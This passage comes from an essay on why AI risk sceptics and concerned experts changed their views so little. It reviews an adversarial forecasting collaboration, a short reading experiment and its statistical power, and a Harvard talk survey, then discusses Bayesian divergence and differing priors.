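The strict definition of catastrophe explains less of the gap between the groups. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 1 per cent, but the concerned group's was 32 per cent. Sceptics could also find a low figure alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

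### Field's reading experiment

Field tried something much shorter with AI experts. Between his survey's two rounds of ratings, they read a randomly assigned passage that took less than five minutes to read.

- One passage, by Stuart Russell, set out the alignment problem.
- Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that concentrates on other technologies.
- The third was from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario.
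- The fourth was a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious use of AI. It served as a control because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Of the 111 participants, 87 reached the final part of the survey. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, although the differences between passages were not significant either. Field thinks the similar responses to such different texts support his view that experts have robust and distinct world views.

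With so few readers, the experiment is weak support for that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change at the usual level of significance, a researcher needs the true change to be at least about

2.8 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the individual changes and n is the number of people. For 87 people, this is 0.3 standard deviations. Field doesn't give s, but if it was about the same as the spread of the ratings on whether catastrophic risks are overstated (1.19), he could reliably detect an average change of about 0.36 points on the five-point scale. If a quarter of the participants had moved one point towards concern and the rest had not moved on average, he would have had only about an even chance of noticing.

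Comparing the texts with one another is even harder, because only about 22 people read each. The smallest detectable difference between two texts is about 0.84 standard deviations, or one point. Field would have needed about 175 readers per text to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

The result rules out a large average change, since a shift of half a point would almost certainly have been visible. The gap between academics and safety researchers on that statement was 1.70 points, so five minutes of reading closed little of it. This conclusion is slightly less certain because 24 people left before the last part, and some may have stopped because the passage annoyed them.

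### An evening at Harvard

Views moved most in the study with the least representative audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

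The survey asked for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same range.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
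| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect if unfamiliarity matters. But before the talk they were at least as worried as people who knew the subject well, so their unfamiliarity hadn't made them sceptical. This may be because of who attended, since people who know little about AI risk but choose to hear a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are probably more open to the idea than those who don't. No similar audience heard a talk by a sceptic, which might have moved newcomers just as far the other way.

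The experts' row is weak evidence because it covers only ten people, who rated their own knowledge of the arguments and may not have worked on AI. Even if each had the same 22 per cent chance of moving up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none of them would move up.

### Why views moved so little

Brief exposure is a good explanation for Field's result but not for that of Rosenberg and colleagues' collaboration, at least on the sceptics' side. Selection may matter more for the sceptics, because they had already spent months in a tournament full of arguments about AI, and anyone those arguments had persuaded would not have qualified as a sceptic.

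Tailoring the arguments to each person might have worked better. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a chatbot presented people with evidence against the particular conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, although many psychologists had assumed such beliefs were almost impossible to correct. But a chatbot can answer a claim about a past event with documents and photographs, and nobody has comparable evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe in 2080.

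The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to assume that a more intelligent species often drives others extinct. Sharing evidence might not bring them together. Suppose both sides learned something five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a person who had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent should move to about 0.5 per cent, and a person at 25 per cent should move to 62.5 per cent. The gap between them would grow from about 25 percentage points to 62, even though they agreed completely about the evidence. To reach 25 per cent, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

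The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of one another's estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the requirement of identical starting assumptions is doubtful in practice. Persistent disagreement therefore doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, although Aumann's theorem gives no reason to think either starting point is good.

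Beliefs about what counts as evidence may be harder to change than beliefs about AI. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned trust such arguments on every subject or only on this one. If only on this one, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that the concerned have little choice, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened, while someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come.

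The first reader answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is bad. This would be more convincing if those records covered similar questions, but in one competition that tested superforecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030, but systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

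Both groups may simply have had good reasons that the other's arguments didn't answer. Small shifts are common when experts collaborate with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants in these collaborations said beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and about 41 per cent said the answer was complicated. Many came to see under what conditions each theory held, without giving up their own.

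### Which shortcuts the results count against

The collaboration is good evidence that these sceptics were not rejecting AI risk in a snap reaction to an absurd-sounding claim. They had spent about two working weeks on the subject, could state the case for concern, and gave a 30 per cent chance to terrible outcomes within a thousand years, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their view. They might still have distrusted extreme predictions after careful thought, as Shah still did after learning the arguments. Researchers who have never studied the subject could be quite different.

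Linear intuition about AI's abilities is also an unlikely explanation, because the sceptics expected AI to outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. It could still affect what they expect to happen after that. They gave a 2 per cent chance to economic growth above 15 per cent in any year before 2070, compared with 43 per cent for the concerned group. Their median date for AI displacing humans was centuries after most of them expected it to surpass human thinking. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on slow change, which could reflect either status quo bias or reasoning from base rates.

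The results provide less evidence about institutional trust. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the two sides disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI, and the sceptics thought the world was more resilient. Nobody tested whether those beliefs came from habit. The three concerned participants became less worried when politicians started paying attention, so their trust was at least based on something they had seen.

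The concerned participants' estimates were still around 20 per cent after 31 hours of work with sceptics, so a single frightening story is unlikely to have caused them. Conformity is harder to rule out, because the most informative short-term question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to simply follow the group. They could test this by asking participants what they would think if those colleagues changed their minds without learning anything new.
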